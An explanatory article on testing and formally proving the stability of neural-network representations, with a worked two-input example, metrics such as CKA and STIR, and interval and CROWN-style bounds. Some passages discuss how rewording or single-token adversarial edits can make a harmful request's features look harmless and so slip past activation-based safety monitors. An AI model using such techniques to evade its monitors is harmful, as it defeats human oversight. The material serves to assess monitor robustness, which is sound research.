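# Certifying that a deployed model's internal representations are stable: robustness tests and formal verification

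## What it means for a representation to be stable

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each label the image might have. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple non-linear function before passing the result on. The numbers a chosen layer outputs for a given input are the network's internal representation of that input, also called its features, activations or embedding. The final layer turns the representation into a decision, such as a label or the next word of a sentence.

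People who deploy a network usually want its output to stay the same when the input changes in small ways that don't affect its meaning, such as a few altered pixels in a picture of a stop sign or a typing error in a question. Yet *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how changes too small for a person to see or hear can flip the output of many trained networks. Testing can find some of these failures. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does, aims to produce a certificate, which is a proof that no change of a stated kind and size alters the result.

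Such certificates exist for small changes, usually on small networks or on networks that researchers have modified to make the proof easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks used in the field's annual competition. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the weights and constants learned in training. The vision transformers, which apply the architecture of today's language models to images, have about 70,000, after their designers cut the number of layers and replaced a normalization step. The sentence classifier has 4,000. No certificate covers rewordings of a prompt to a frontier language model.

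### A network small enough to follow by hand

A network with two inputs can illustrate most of the ideas in this field. It uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
score = h1 + h2 − 0.7

The representation is the pair h = (h1, h2). A positive score means class A, and any other score means class B. The reference input (0.5, 0.2) has the representation (0.7, 0.3) and a score of 0.3, so the model assigns it to class A.

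A transformation is a rule that changes an input, such as rotating an image or replacing a word with a synonym. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) writes φ(x) for the representation of an input x, and g for a transformation. The representation is equivariant if a single map M can predict the effect of the transformation on the representation of every input: φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x). Invariance is the special case in which M is the identity map, so φ(gx) ≈ φ(x). Lenc and Vedaldi add that M should be simple, for example linear. If the input can be recovered from the representation, some M always exists, so its existence alone is uninformative.

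The small network is exactly equivariant to flipping the sign of x2, which swaps h1 and h2. The input (0.5, −0.2) therefore has the representation (0.3, 0.7). The score is a sum that does not depend on the order of h1 and h2, so it is invariant to the flip even though the representation is not.

### Saying exactly what must hold

Calling a change small requires a way to measure it. Raising x2 in the reference input from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the representation from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2). The L2 norm of this change, its Euclidean length, is about 0.14. The L-infinity norm, the largest change in any single coordinate, is 0.1. Either norm can define a perturbation set, which is the exact set of changed inputs being considered. For example, all inputs within L-infinity distance 0.2 of the reference form a square, with x1 between 0.3 and 0.7 and x2 between 0 and 0.4. In the competition's vision-transformer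 benchmark, the perturbation set allows every pixel to change by up to 1/255, about one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

A specification combines the perturbation set with a requirement. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) expresses it as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Here the precondition might be "x lies in the square" and the postcondition "the score is positive". Any input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition is a counterexample. One is (0.3, 0.2), which has representation (0.5, 0.1) and score −0.1.

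The precondition is easy to write for changes in brightness but hard to write for changes in language. Albarghouthi gives the example of replacing "delightful" with "enjoyable" in a film review, where the precondition can be written once someone has supplied a list of synonyms. Free rewording has no such list. The ISO/IEC international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) notes that the number of valid English sentences is infinite, and suggests bounding the domain with attributes such as a maximum length. A length limit makes the set finite but does not identify which sentences mean the same thing. Some verification researchers, including Albarghouthi, hold that specification is harder than verification.

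Most specifications are also local, meaning that they cover only one input and others close to it. In the standard's example, the model must still label one car photograph "car" after any rotation of up to five degrees. A proof for that photograph does not cover a different one.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if, given enough time, it always returns "true" or "false". A certificate requires soundness but not completeness. The competition's scoring reflects the importance of soundness: it awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs, so its positive verdicts may well be right but are not proofs. Its entry in the competition report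 describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

Brau and colleagues define a certificate for a classifier as a radius around an input within which the predicted label cannot change. They stress that this makes the prediction stable but not necessarily correct. If the network is confidently wrong about an input, even a sound certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, and so stays wrong, within that radius.

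### Tried, probable, or proved for every input

"Stable" can mean three things of very different strength, as the square around the reference input shows. The weakest is that the decision stays the same on the inputs tried. This is true if a tester holds x1 at 0.5 and tries x2 at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, because the score is 0.3 every time. A stronger claim is that the decision is likely to be A for a point drawn at random from the whole square. About 12% of the square's area belongs to class B, so that probability is about 0.88. The strongest claim is that the decision is A for every input in the square, which the counterexample above disproves.

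If the square is shrunk to 0.1 in each direction, that last claim becomes true. x1 is then at least 0.4, and h1 + h2 is never less than 2·x1, so the score never drops below 0.1. This algebra is a certificate covering the infinitely many inputs in the square.

Published results on language models mostly concern only the inputs tested. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines how language models choose between protecting a living creature and protecting an object, for instance whether to get a dog or a watercolor out of the rain first. To test whether wording drove the results, the researchers had another model paraphrase 285 prompts and kept the 262 rewrites that passed review. They found no statistically reliable shift across four models, but state that arbitrary rewording could still have an effect. They also compared rates over the whole collection, which can hold steady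 even if the models' choices on individual prompts flip in opposite directions.

A deliberate search for failures is a harder test, but it has the same logical form. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) explains that a successful attack proves that a failure exists, but an attack that runs out of steps doesn't prove that there are none.

Probabilistic claims require a distribution from which to sample inputs. In the version that Mu and Lim review, the share of nearby inputs that the network misclassifies must be below a tolerance κ. No finite sample can confirm this with certainty, so practitioners add a second number, α, for the chance that the sample leads to a wrong conclusion.

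Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, derive guarantees of this type for random changes such as altered formatting and typing errors, and apply them to three open models with seven to eight billion parameters. In the simplest case, with probability at least 1 − φ, a given output of the network moves by less than

ε = C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ)).

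Here C bounds the average shift that the random changes cause, c is the largest change to any coordinate, n is the number of coordinates, and m is the number of inputs in the collection. The output's Lipschitz constant, γ, limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. As φ shrinks toward zero, ε grows without limit, so the formula cannot give a useful guarantee that covers every perturbation. It also doesn't cover someone who deliberately picks the worst typing error, because that error is not drawn from the distribution.

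Some work combines formal verification with sampling. The verifier in *BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds that are certain to hold for a single prompt. *BEAVER* applies it to 300 sampled prompts per task, so its results for the whole distribution of prompts hold only with 95% confidence. In a privacy task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models.

ISO/IEC reserves the term "stability criterion" for the strongest claim, one that must hold within a specific domain and not just on a set of examples or a validation dataset. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) writes this claim as f(x) ≥ 0 for all x in D, where D is the perturbation set and f is the original label's lead over each rival. The paper also notes that f is normally computed for an idealized network using exact real numbers, while the deployed model rounds.

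### Two things that can be stable

All of these definitions concern the output. ISO/IEC defines stability as the extent to which "the output of a neural network remains the same", and a later draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC (2025), also refers to invariant output. Albarghouthi notes that the usual properties specify what a network produces but not how it produces it. The representation is separate from the output and can change even when the decision does not.

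In the small network, even a perfect certificate for the decision would not limit how far the representation can move. Raising x2 by 0.1 moves h from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2) but leaves the score at 0.3, and no change to x2 alone can bring the score below that. With x2 at 10, the representation is (10.5, 0) and the decision is still A.

In general, many different representations can produce the same output. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) explains that in a language model, a token wins when its score is at least as high as every other token's, and a whole region of representations satisfies these inequalities. In the small network, the region for class A is everything with h1 + h2 above 0.7. Training can produce a network whose representation varies within such a region. *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (Zaidi,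 Boix and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network might handle blurred images with parts that specialize in them, in which case its accuracy holds up although its representation changes.

In large models, too, the representation can change substantially while the answer stays the same. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, placed text over photographs and asked a vision-language model multiple-choice questions about them. The answer changed in 19% of trials. The representation of the model's freely generated answer moved, on average over all trials, by 78% of the typical distance between two unrelated images, though some of that movement may come from differently worded answers. Answers and representations are still related. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that changes that altered the answer also moved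 the activations more, on average, at every layer. But for changes to the image, this gap narrowed in the last layers, where one would expect it to be widest. Measuring both is safer. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) does so for networks that compute human-readable concepts before they choose a label, counting flipped concepts and flipped labels separately.

The movement matters when something other than the original decision depends on the representation, such as a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from it. Suppose a probe on the small network raises an alarm when h1 − h2 − 0.5 is positive. At the reference input this value is −0.1, so there is no alarm. After x2 rises by 0.1, the value is +0.1 and the alarm goes off, although the network's decision and score do not change.

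Conversely, a small enough change in the representation is guaranteed to leave the decision unchanged. The score is a linear readout, a weighted sum of h1 and h2 plus a constant, so it can change by at most the L2 length of the weights times the L2 distance that h moves. The weights (1, 1) have length √2 and the score has a margin of 0.3 above zero, so the decision cannot change as long as h moves by less than 0.3/√2, about 0.21. This limit is exact, since moving h by that distance straight toward the boundary brings it to (0.55, 0.15), where the score is zero. Brau and colleagues apply the same inequality to the whole network, dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant to get a safe radius around the input.

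So a stable representation guarantees the decision only if there is a numerical bound on how far h can move, and that bound is smaller than the margin allows. Staying within this limit is sufficient but not necessary. Raising x2 by 0.25 moves h by about 0.35, well past the limit, and the decision is still A. Each readout also has its own limit. The probe is only 0.1 from its threshold and its weights also have length √2, so its limit is about 0.07. A proof that h moves by less than 0.07 would protect both the decision and the probe.

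## How the stability of representations is tested, and what tests have found

In a network with two inputs, we can use algebra to calculate how far the representation can move before a decision or a probe's output changes. Nobody can yet do this for every rewording of a prompt to a large language model, so researchers change the inputs and measure how much the activations change.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, describes tools that translate a model's activations into text. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Such a monitor could miss a harmful request if rewording it changes the activations enough, even when the model's answer stays the same.

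### Running a test

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one vector per token. A tester first chooses which of these vectors to examine. Most of the language-model studies below use the vector at the last token, from which the model predicts the next token.

Whether a model seems stable can depend on which layer is tested, and testing only an early layer would make almost any model seem stable. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked six open models different questions about the same texts or images, such as what topic a story has and what emotion it expresses. They measured the squared distance that the activations moved, relative to the activations' squared length. This ratio was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and between 0.1 and 1 in the last ones.

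The tester then needs a transformation that preserves whatever should stay the same. Some transformations of computer code do this exactly. For example, Chang and Chang (2025), in *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, propose renaming a program's variables, which does not change what the program computes. Paraphrasing ordinary prose may change its meaning, so someone has to check each paraphrase, whether a person or another model wrote it.

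The tester applies the transformation to many inputs and measures the distance between the representations of each original and its transformed version. This distance means little by itself, so the tester compares it with a baseline, usually the distance between the representations of inputs that differ in meaning.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) built 1,400 groups of sentences for *Invariant Features in Language Models*. Each group has one original, 20 paraphrases and, as baselines, 10 sentences on the same topic with a different meaning and 10 on other topics. One original is "What is the official language of France?" Its paraphrases include a question about which language holds official status in France, and its same-topic sentences include "What is the national currency of France?" The currency question shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does, so a representation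 that mostly tracked wording would change more for the paraphrase, and the test would expose this. A test with only unrelated sentences as a baseline would be easier to pass.

### What each measure can and cannot detect

Write a for the representation of an original input and b for that of its transformed version. The simplest comparison is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them:

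cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. In the small network, halving the reference input to (0.25, 0.1) halves the representation to (0.35, 0.15). The cosine is exactly 1, but the score falls from 0.3 to −0.2 and the decision changes. Representations can also differ in ways that matter when their cosine is slightly below 1. When x2 rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the cosine is 0.987, but the probe's alarm goes off.

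Relative distance takes length into account and has the baseline built in:

relative distance = ‖a − b‖ / (average distance between the representations of unrelated inputs)

A value of 0 means the representation didn't move, and a value near 1 means the transformation moved it about as far as swapping in an unrelated input would. Wani and colleagues' figure of 78% is of this kind. The measure doesn't capture the direction of the movement. Raising x2 by 0.1 and lowering x1 by 0.1 both move the small network's representation by 0.14, but only the change to x1 affects the score, cutting it from 0.3 to 0.1.

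Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole collections of representations. The tester puts the originals in the rows of a matrix Y and the transformed versions in the rows of Z, and subtracts each column's average. In its common linear form,

CKA(Y, Z) = ‖YᵀZ‖² / (‖YᵀY‖ ‖ZᵀZ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two collections have the same internal arrangement, even if one is a rotated, mirrored, shifted or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. This is useful for comparing two networks, whose coordinates have no reason to match. It is risky for testing one network. Flipping the sign of x2 swaps h1 and h2 for every input, so CKA is 1, although nearly every representation has moved. At x2 = 0.3 the probe's alarm is on, and at x2 = −0.3 it is off.

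A shift can matter just as much in a large model. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that a shift, the same vector added to the activations for every text or image, accounted for the largest share of the change they could explain between two prompts. Adding only this shift at one layer steered the models' answers substantially toward the other prompt's question. CKA subtracts the average before comparing representations, so it would not detect the shift.

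Probe transfer tests a readout directly. The tester trains a probe c on representations of original inputs, with correct labels y, and then scores it on the transformed ones:

transfer accuracy = the share of inputs x for which c(φ(gx)) = y

Many studies report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a transformation raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would start going off for harmless inputs. Probe transfer is the most relevant test for someone running a monitor, but it covers only the information that this one probe reads.

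### Whether two networks ignore the same changes

When a company retrains a model, it may want to know whether the new version ignores the same changes to its inputs as the old one. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) argue that CKA is not suited to testing this, because it only compares how two networks represent a fixed set of inputs, and finding out what a network ignores requires changing the inputs.

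Their measure, Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR), does so. It starts with an image x and a reference network m1. An optimizer begins with random pixels and adjusts them until m1 gives the result, x′, almost the same representation as x. The two images may look very different, but m1 barely distinguishes them. A second network, m2, then processes both. With X for a batch of originals and X′ for their counterparts,

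STIR(m2 | m1) = the average over batches of CKA(m2(X), m2(X′)).

A high value means that m2 also ignores the differences that m1 ignores. The measure is asymmetric. For example, a network that gives every input the same representation shares all of m1's invariances, but m1 does not share all of that network's invariances.

Nanda and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on small photographs, varying only the random starting weights. CKA between the copies was 0.967, which suggests near-identical networks, but STIR was only 0.605 in one direction and 0.562 in the other. When they repeated the experiment with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, CKA was slightly lower, at 0.937, while STIR rose to about 0.93 in both directions. So CKA ranked the two pairs in the wrong order for this purpose.

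### Random samples and worst cases

All of these measures depend on which transformed inputs the tester tries. Random sampling estimates how often a problem occurs, but it can miss a rare one. Suppose each input of the small network can move by up to 0.16 from the reference, so that the possible inputs form a square. About 3% of this square belongs to class B, and a sample of 20 random points misses that region more than half the time.

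A worst-case search uses the network itself to find the failure. The gradient of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest, points along x1 at the reference input. Stepping the opposite way takes x1 to 0.34, where the score is −0.02, so a single step finds the counterexample. To test a representation instead of a decision, the search looks for the allowed input that moves the representation furthest:

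maximize ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over all x′ in the perturbation set

In a large network, the search follows the gradient for many small steps and can get stuck before it reaches the maximum, so its result is only a lower limit on how far the representation can move.

Choosing inputs to expose differences can give much lower scores than sampling them randomly. In a second version of STIR, Nanda and colleagues chose each x′ so that m1 still represented it like x, but m2 represented it as differently as possible. Scores fell from about 0.6 to below 0.1 for the two ordinary networks, and from about 0.93 to below 0.1 for the adversarially trained pair. These images also started as random pixels, so they may not look like anything a camera would produce. The results show that m1 ignores some changes that m2 does not, but not that a user would ever encounter such changes.

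Text is harder to search because a token can't change by a small amount. Trying every possible edit is practical only for the smallest edits. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, such as Llama 3's, a 20-token prompt has about 2.6 million variants that replace one token, and about 3 trillion that replace two. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers developed to find prompts that elicit harmful answers. It uses gradients to shortlist promising replacement tokens, runs the model on a batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

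### What tests of image models found

An image classifier trained on blurred pictures usually becomes good at recognizing them. One long-standing explanation is that its units, the individual coordinates of its representations, have become invariant to blur. Zaidi and colleagues tested this by showing networks some categories both with and without a transformation, and the remaining categories only without it. The network's robustness should carry over to the remaining categories if it has learned invariant features, but not if it has only learned what the transformed versions of particular objects look like.

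When only a few categories were transformed in training, robustness did not carry over to the others. Accuracy on those few was close to 100%, apparently because the blur itself had become a clue to the category, and the networks mostly misclassified other blurred images as belonging to those few. Accuracy on the other categories rose as more categories were transformed. The gain was considerable for blur and other filters, but only a few percentage points for rotations of 90 or 180 degrees, even when almost every category had appeared rotated in training.

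The researchers also measured the invariance of single units. For unit k, with activity f_k(x) on the original image and f_k(gx) on the transformed one,

invariance = 1 − |f_k(gx) − f_k(x)| / (f_k(gx) + f_k(x)).

This number is 1 if the activity does not change and 0 if the transformation switches the unit fully on or off. When the small network's reference input is flipped, h1 falls from 0.7 to 0.3, which gives 0.6. Zaidi and colleagues averaged this number only over images that activate the unit, because a unit that stays silent would score 1 despite being useless. They report that invariance emerges in individual units and helps with categories that the network never saw transformed.

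Larger models trained on hundreds of millions of images were robust without being invariant. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) applied 30 transformations, including blur, noise, recoloring and artistic styles, to the ImageNet photo collection. They trained small probes to identify, from the embedding alone, which transformation, if any, had been used. Across six embeddings, the probes were right 93% to 98% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Even SimCLR, which is trained to give similar embeddings to differently altered copies of an image, kept enough information to detect blur, one of the alterations used in that training. Embeddings that held more information about the transformation did not perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of images, and the researchers conclude that the models' robustness "is not due to invariance".

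This is strong evidence against exact invariance, but it gives little indication of how far the representations move. A probe can detect a tiny movement if the movement is always in the same direction, and such a movement might be far too small to affect any decision. Wani and colleagues' experiment with text placed over photographs provides some of the missing evidence, because the representations moved a long way while most answers stayed the same.

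### What tests of language models found

Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the part of a representation that follows meaning and ignores wording. They tested nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. For every direction v in the space of activations, they computed

λ(v) = (average squared movement along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared movement along v when only the wording changes).

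A direction with a large λ responds to meaning but not to wording. The small network illustrates this if changes to x1 represent changes in meaning and changes to x2 represent changes in wording. Near the reference input, changing x1 moves h along (1, 1) and changing x2 moves it along (1, −1). So λ is infinite for (1, 1), the direction the score depends on, and zero for (1, −1), the direction the probe depends on. The researchers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

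They then tested whether the models use these directions. They took the last token's activation for one sentence, replaced only its component along the high-λ directions with the one from another sentence, and let the model continue. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. Across the nine models, the divergence was between 0.03 and 0.05 when the second sentence was a paraphrase, between 0.34 and 0.43 when it was on the same topic but had a different meaning, and about 0.98 when it came from another group.

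Part of the representation is therefore nearly stable under rewording, and the model's output depends on that part. The researchers used fresh paraphrases for the final test, but they had picked these directions for their stability, so the result does not extend to the rest of the representation. Swapping the remaining component between paraphrases noticeably changed the output. The directions also differ from one group of sentences to the next. The researchers had ten paraphrases for finding the directions in each group, and ten paraphrases can reveal at most ten independent ways for the activations to move, in a space with thousands of dimensions. A monitor that has to handle any request would need directions that work for all requests.

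The wording of an instruction seems to matter less in later layers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted a map that turns a model's activations under a question about topic into its activations under a question about emotion. They fitted the map with a paraphrase of the emotion question and evaluated it on the original wording, using stories that had played no part in the fitting. With X_A for the activations under the topic question, X_B for those under the emotion question and f for the map, the score was

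R² = 1 − ‖X_B − f(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖².

In Llama3-8B, the result nearly matched that of a map fitted with the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model that answered questions about artistic style, the two results were close only in deeper layers. The mismatch in early layers may matter little, because the prompt has hardly changed the activations there. The test covered one dataset and three paraphrases per model.

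In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence from the model's representation of the sentence alone. They then varied how the question was asked. When the question was what language a sentence is in, asking it in Spanish or Italian instead of English or Chinese lowered the probes' score by an average of 12.5 points on Gemma-2-2B. On Llama-3.1-8B, only Italian lowered it, by 6.7 points. When the question was whether a sentence is true, changing the answer options from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and "No" or "Valid" and "Invalid" had little effect on Llama but a substantial one on Gemma, especially in early layers.

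In this design, the sentence's representation is the same for every version of the question, and only the answer the probe has to predict varies. The drops therefore show that a probe's success can depend on the wording of the question used to train it, not that the representation changed.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (*The Confidence Manifold*, 2026) report one of the most favorable results for a probe. They gave 11 models questions with correct and incorrect answers, and trained probes to tell from the activations whether an answer was correct. To check that the probes weren't detecting style, they wrote each answer in five ways for one model, Qwen2-7B. Within the few dimensions that best separate correct from incorrect answers, the variance was 242.80 between versions of the same answer and 4,223.64 between correct and incorrect answers, so style accounted for 5.4% of the total. A probe trained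 on the original answers had an AUC of 0.998 on those answers and 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions.

Most of that drop probably comes from the new questions rather than the paraphrasing, since a probe on the same model scored 0.94 on unseen questions with the original answers. But the paraphrases were very mild. Four of the five versions only put a phrase such as "In other words" or "Simply put" in front of an unchanged answer, and the probe reads the last token, which comes after the answer. The 5.4% also applies only to dimensions chosen because they separate correct from incorrect answers, so style could account for much more of the full representation.

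The same probes failed when the type of question changed, which testing only small changes in wording would not have revealed. When trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, they averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which is worse than guessing, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The information was present, but along a direction almost perpendicular to the one the first probe had learned. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models tested.

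### Features under paraphrase and attack

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers call these numbers features, and hope that each corresponds to a concept a person can name. In the TopK design, the autoencoder gives every feature a score and keeps only the k highest. A feature that represents a concept should stay active when a sentence is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens:

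sensitivity of a feature = the probability that it is active on a paraphrase, given that it is active on the original

Researchers trained autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured each feature's sensitivity, meaning how often it stayed active when a sentence was reworded. Common features, active on at least half of the activations, were very stable. Their sensitivity fell only from 0.998 to 0.956 as the autoencoder grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and k, the number of features active at once, increased with it. For rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of the activations, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585. So even in the best of these autoencoders, rewording a sentence switched off a rare feature about a third of the time. A monitor for unusual and dangerous requests would presumably depend on rare features.

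To find the cause, the team varied the number of features and k separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the number of features made almost no difference. The autoencoder reproduced the model's activations more accurately as k grew, so an engineer who chose by accuracy alone would pick the less stable version.

As with the small network's decision, a feature's stability depends on its margin. Active features that scored barely above the cutoff switched off under paraphrase 94.1% of the time, while those far above it did so only 0.6% of the time. The researchers used this to fix part of the problem, training the autoencoder to keep a sentence's active features ranked above their closest competitors when it processes a paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts. Perfect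 sensitivity may not be the right target, however, because some rare features represent a particular word or construction and should switch off when a paraphrase removes it.

Li and colleagues examined the worst case for larger models, Llama3-8B and two versions of Gemma 2. They allowed the search to replace or add a single token, and measured how many of the most active features two inputs share:

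overlap = (number of features among the k most active for both inputs) / k

In some attacks, the researchers tried to change a prompt's features as much as possible. In others, they tried to make the features resemble those of an unrelated prompt, for instance to give a harmful request the features of a harmless one. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the feature overlap with the unrelated text. The attacks succeeded in most of the settings tested, and the researchers conclude that these features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

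The study assumes that small edits cause only small changes in meaning, and the search has no way to check this. A single token such as "not" can change the meaning of a sentence, and then the features ought to change. But the language model's own activations barely moved during the attacks, and they should have moved more if the edits had changed the meaning much. The weakness therefore seems to lie mainly in the step from activations to features. Huang and colleagues' margins suggest why, since a tiny change in activations is enough to switch a feature that is close to its cutoff. Neither team tested the text-producing tools that Lindsey describes, so it is unknown whether those share the weakness. The success rates that Li and colleagues report are averages over every position in the prompt, and an attacker who could choose the position would do at least as well.

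## Proving bounds by following ranges through the layers

Even a thorough search can miss a failure. In an example from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), a gradient search with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no altered version of a handwritten eight that the network misclassified. An exhaustive search then found one, within the same limits, that the network classified as a two.

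A verifier avoids this problem by handling the whole perturbation set at once. For each layer, it computes a set guaranteed to contain every value the layer can take, then checks whether everything in the last set meets the requirement. The exact set quickly becomes too complicated to describe, so the verifier uses a simpler, larger set that contains it. The proof is still sound because a requirement that holds for the larger set also holds for the exact one. But if the larger set includes values the network can never produce, the verifier may fail to prove a requirement that the network meets.

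### Intervals

The simplest such set is a box, which gives a lowest and a highest value for each number in the layer. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and its inputs lie in a box with center μ and half-widths r. Its outputs then lie in a box with

center Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier can simply apply it to both ends of each range. Gowal and colleagues call this interval bound propagation. It costs about as much as running the network twice.

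If each input to the small network can change by up to 0.1, x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. Then x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and x1 − x2 between 0.1 and 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and these are also the ranges of h1 and h2. Combining these ranges gives a lowest possible score of 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.1 and a highest of 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.7. Because this range includes negative scores, we can't use it to prove that the decision stays the same, even though the true range is 0.1 to 0.5.

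A score of −0.1 would require both h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.1. No input produces both, because h1 reaches 0.5 only when x2 is 0.1 and h2 reaches 0.1 only when x2 is 0.3. The interval calculation still combines these two worst cases because it keeps a separate range for each value, and separate ranges don't record that h1 and h2 both depend on x2. It therefore doesn't account for x2 canceling out when the network adds them.

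At radius r, the interval method gives a lower bound of 0.3 − 4r on the score, while the true minimum is 0.3 − 2r. The method therefore certifies the decision only up to a radius of 0.075, half the true value of 0.15. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer.

### Linear bounds

A verifier can preserve the dependency by working with formulas and inserting numbers only at the end. At radius 0.1, both ReLUs always receive positive inputs, so h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2. Substituting these into the score gives 2x1 − 0.7, whose lowest value is exactly 0.1.

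For a formula a·x + c and inputs within distance ε of a reference x0, the lowest value is

a·x0 + c − ε‖a‖\*.

Here ‖a‖\* is the sum of the absolute values of a's coordinates if the distance is measured in the L-infinity norm, and a's ordinary length if it is measured in the L2 norm. In the example, a is (2, 0), which gives 0.3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1.

This substitution is exact only if every ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the perturbation set. If an input can be positive or negative, the neuron is undecided, and no single linear formula describes it. Two closely related methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, enclose such a neuron between two straight lines. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural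 Networks*.

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l = −1 and u = 3. The upper line connects the ReLU's values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) = 0.75z + 0.75.

The lower line can be λz for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Both methods set λ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. Here the area is 2 for slope 1 and 6 for slope 0, so the lower line is z itself. The lines still allow values that the ReLU can't produce. At z = 0, for example, the ReLU's output is 0, but the upper line allows anything up to 0.75.

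Both ReLUs in the small network have this input range if the reference input is (1, 0) and the radius is 1, so that x1 lies between 0 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. Suppose someone wants to prove that h1 − h2, the quantity the probe reads, never exceeds 2.2 in this square. The true maximum is 2. Intervals give 3, because h1 could be 3 and h2 could be 0. Using the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2 gives

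h1 − h2 ≤ 0.75(x1 + x2) + 0.75 − (x1 − x2) = −0.25x1 + 1.75x2 + 0.75,

which is at most 2.5. The choice with the smallest area is not the best one here. With a slope of 0.75 for the lower line, x1 cancels out and the bound falls to 2.25.

Later versions of CROWN search for good slopes by gradient ascent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and the proof will still be sound. But no slope brings the bound in this example below 2.25, so linear bounds alone cannot prove the limit of 2.2.

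Whether a proof succeeds can also depend on how the verifier expresses the requirement. Singh and colleagues work through a network with two class scores, whose first layer is the same as the small network's. When the scores are bounded separately, the first lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which class wins. Bounding the first score minus the second as a single formula gives a range of 1 to 4, which proves that the first class always wins.

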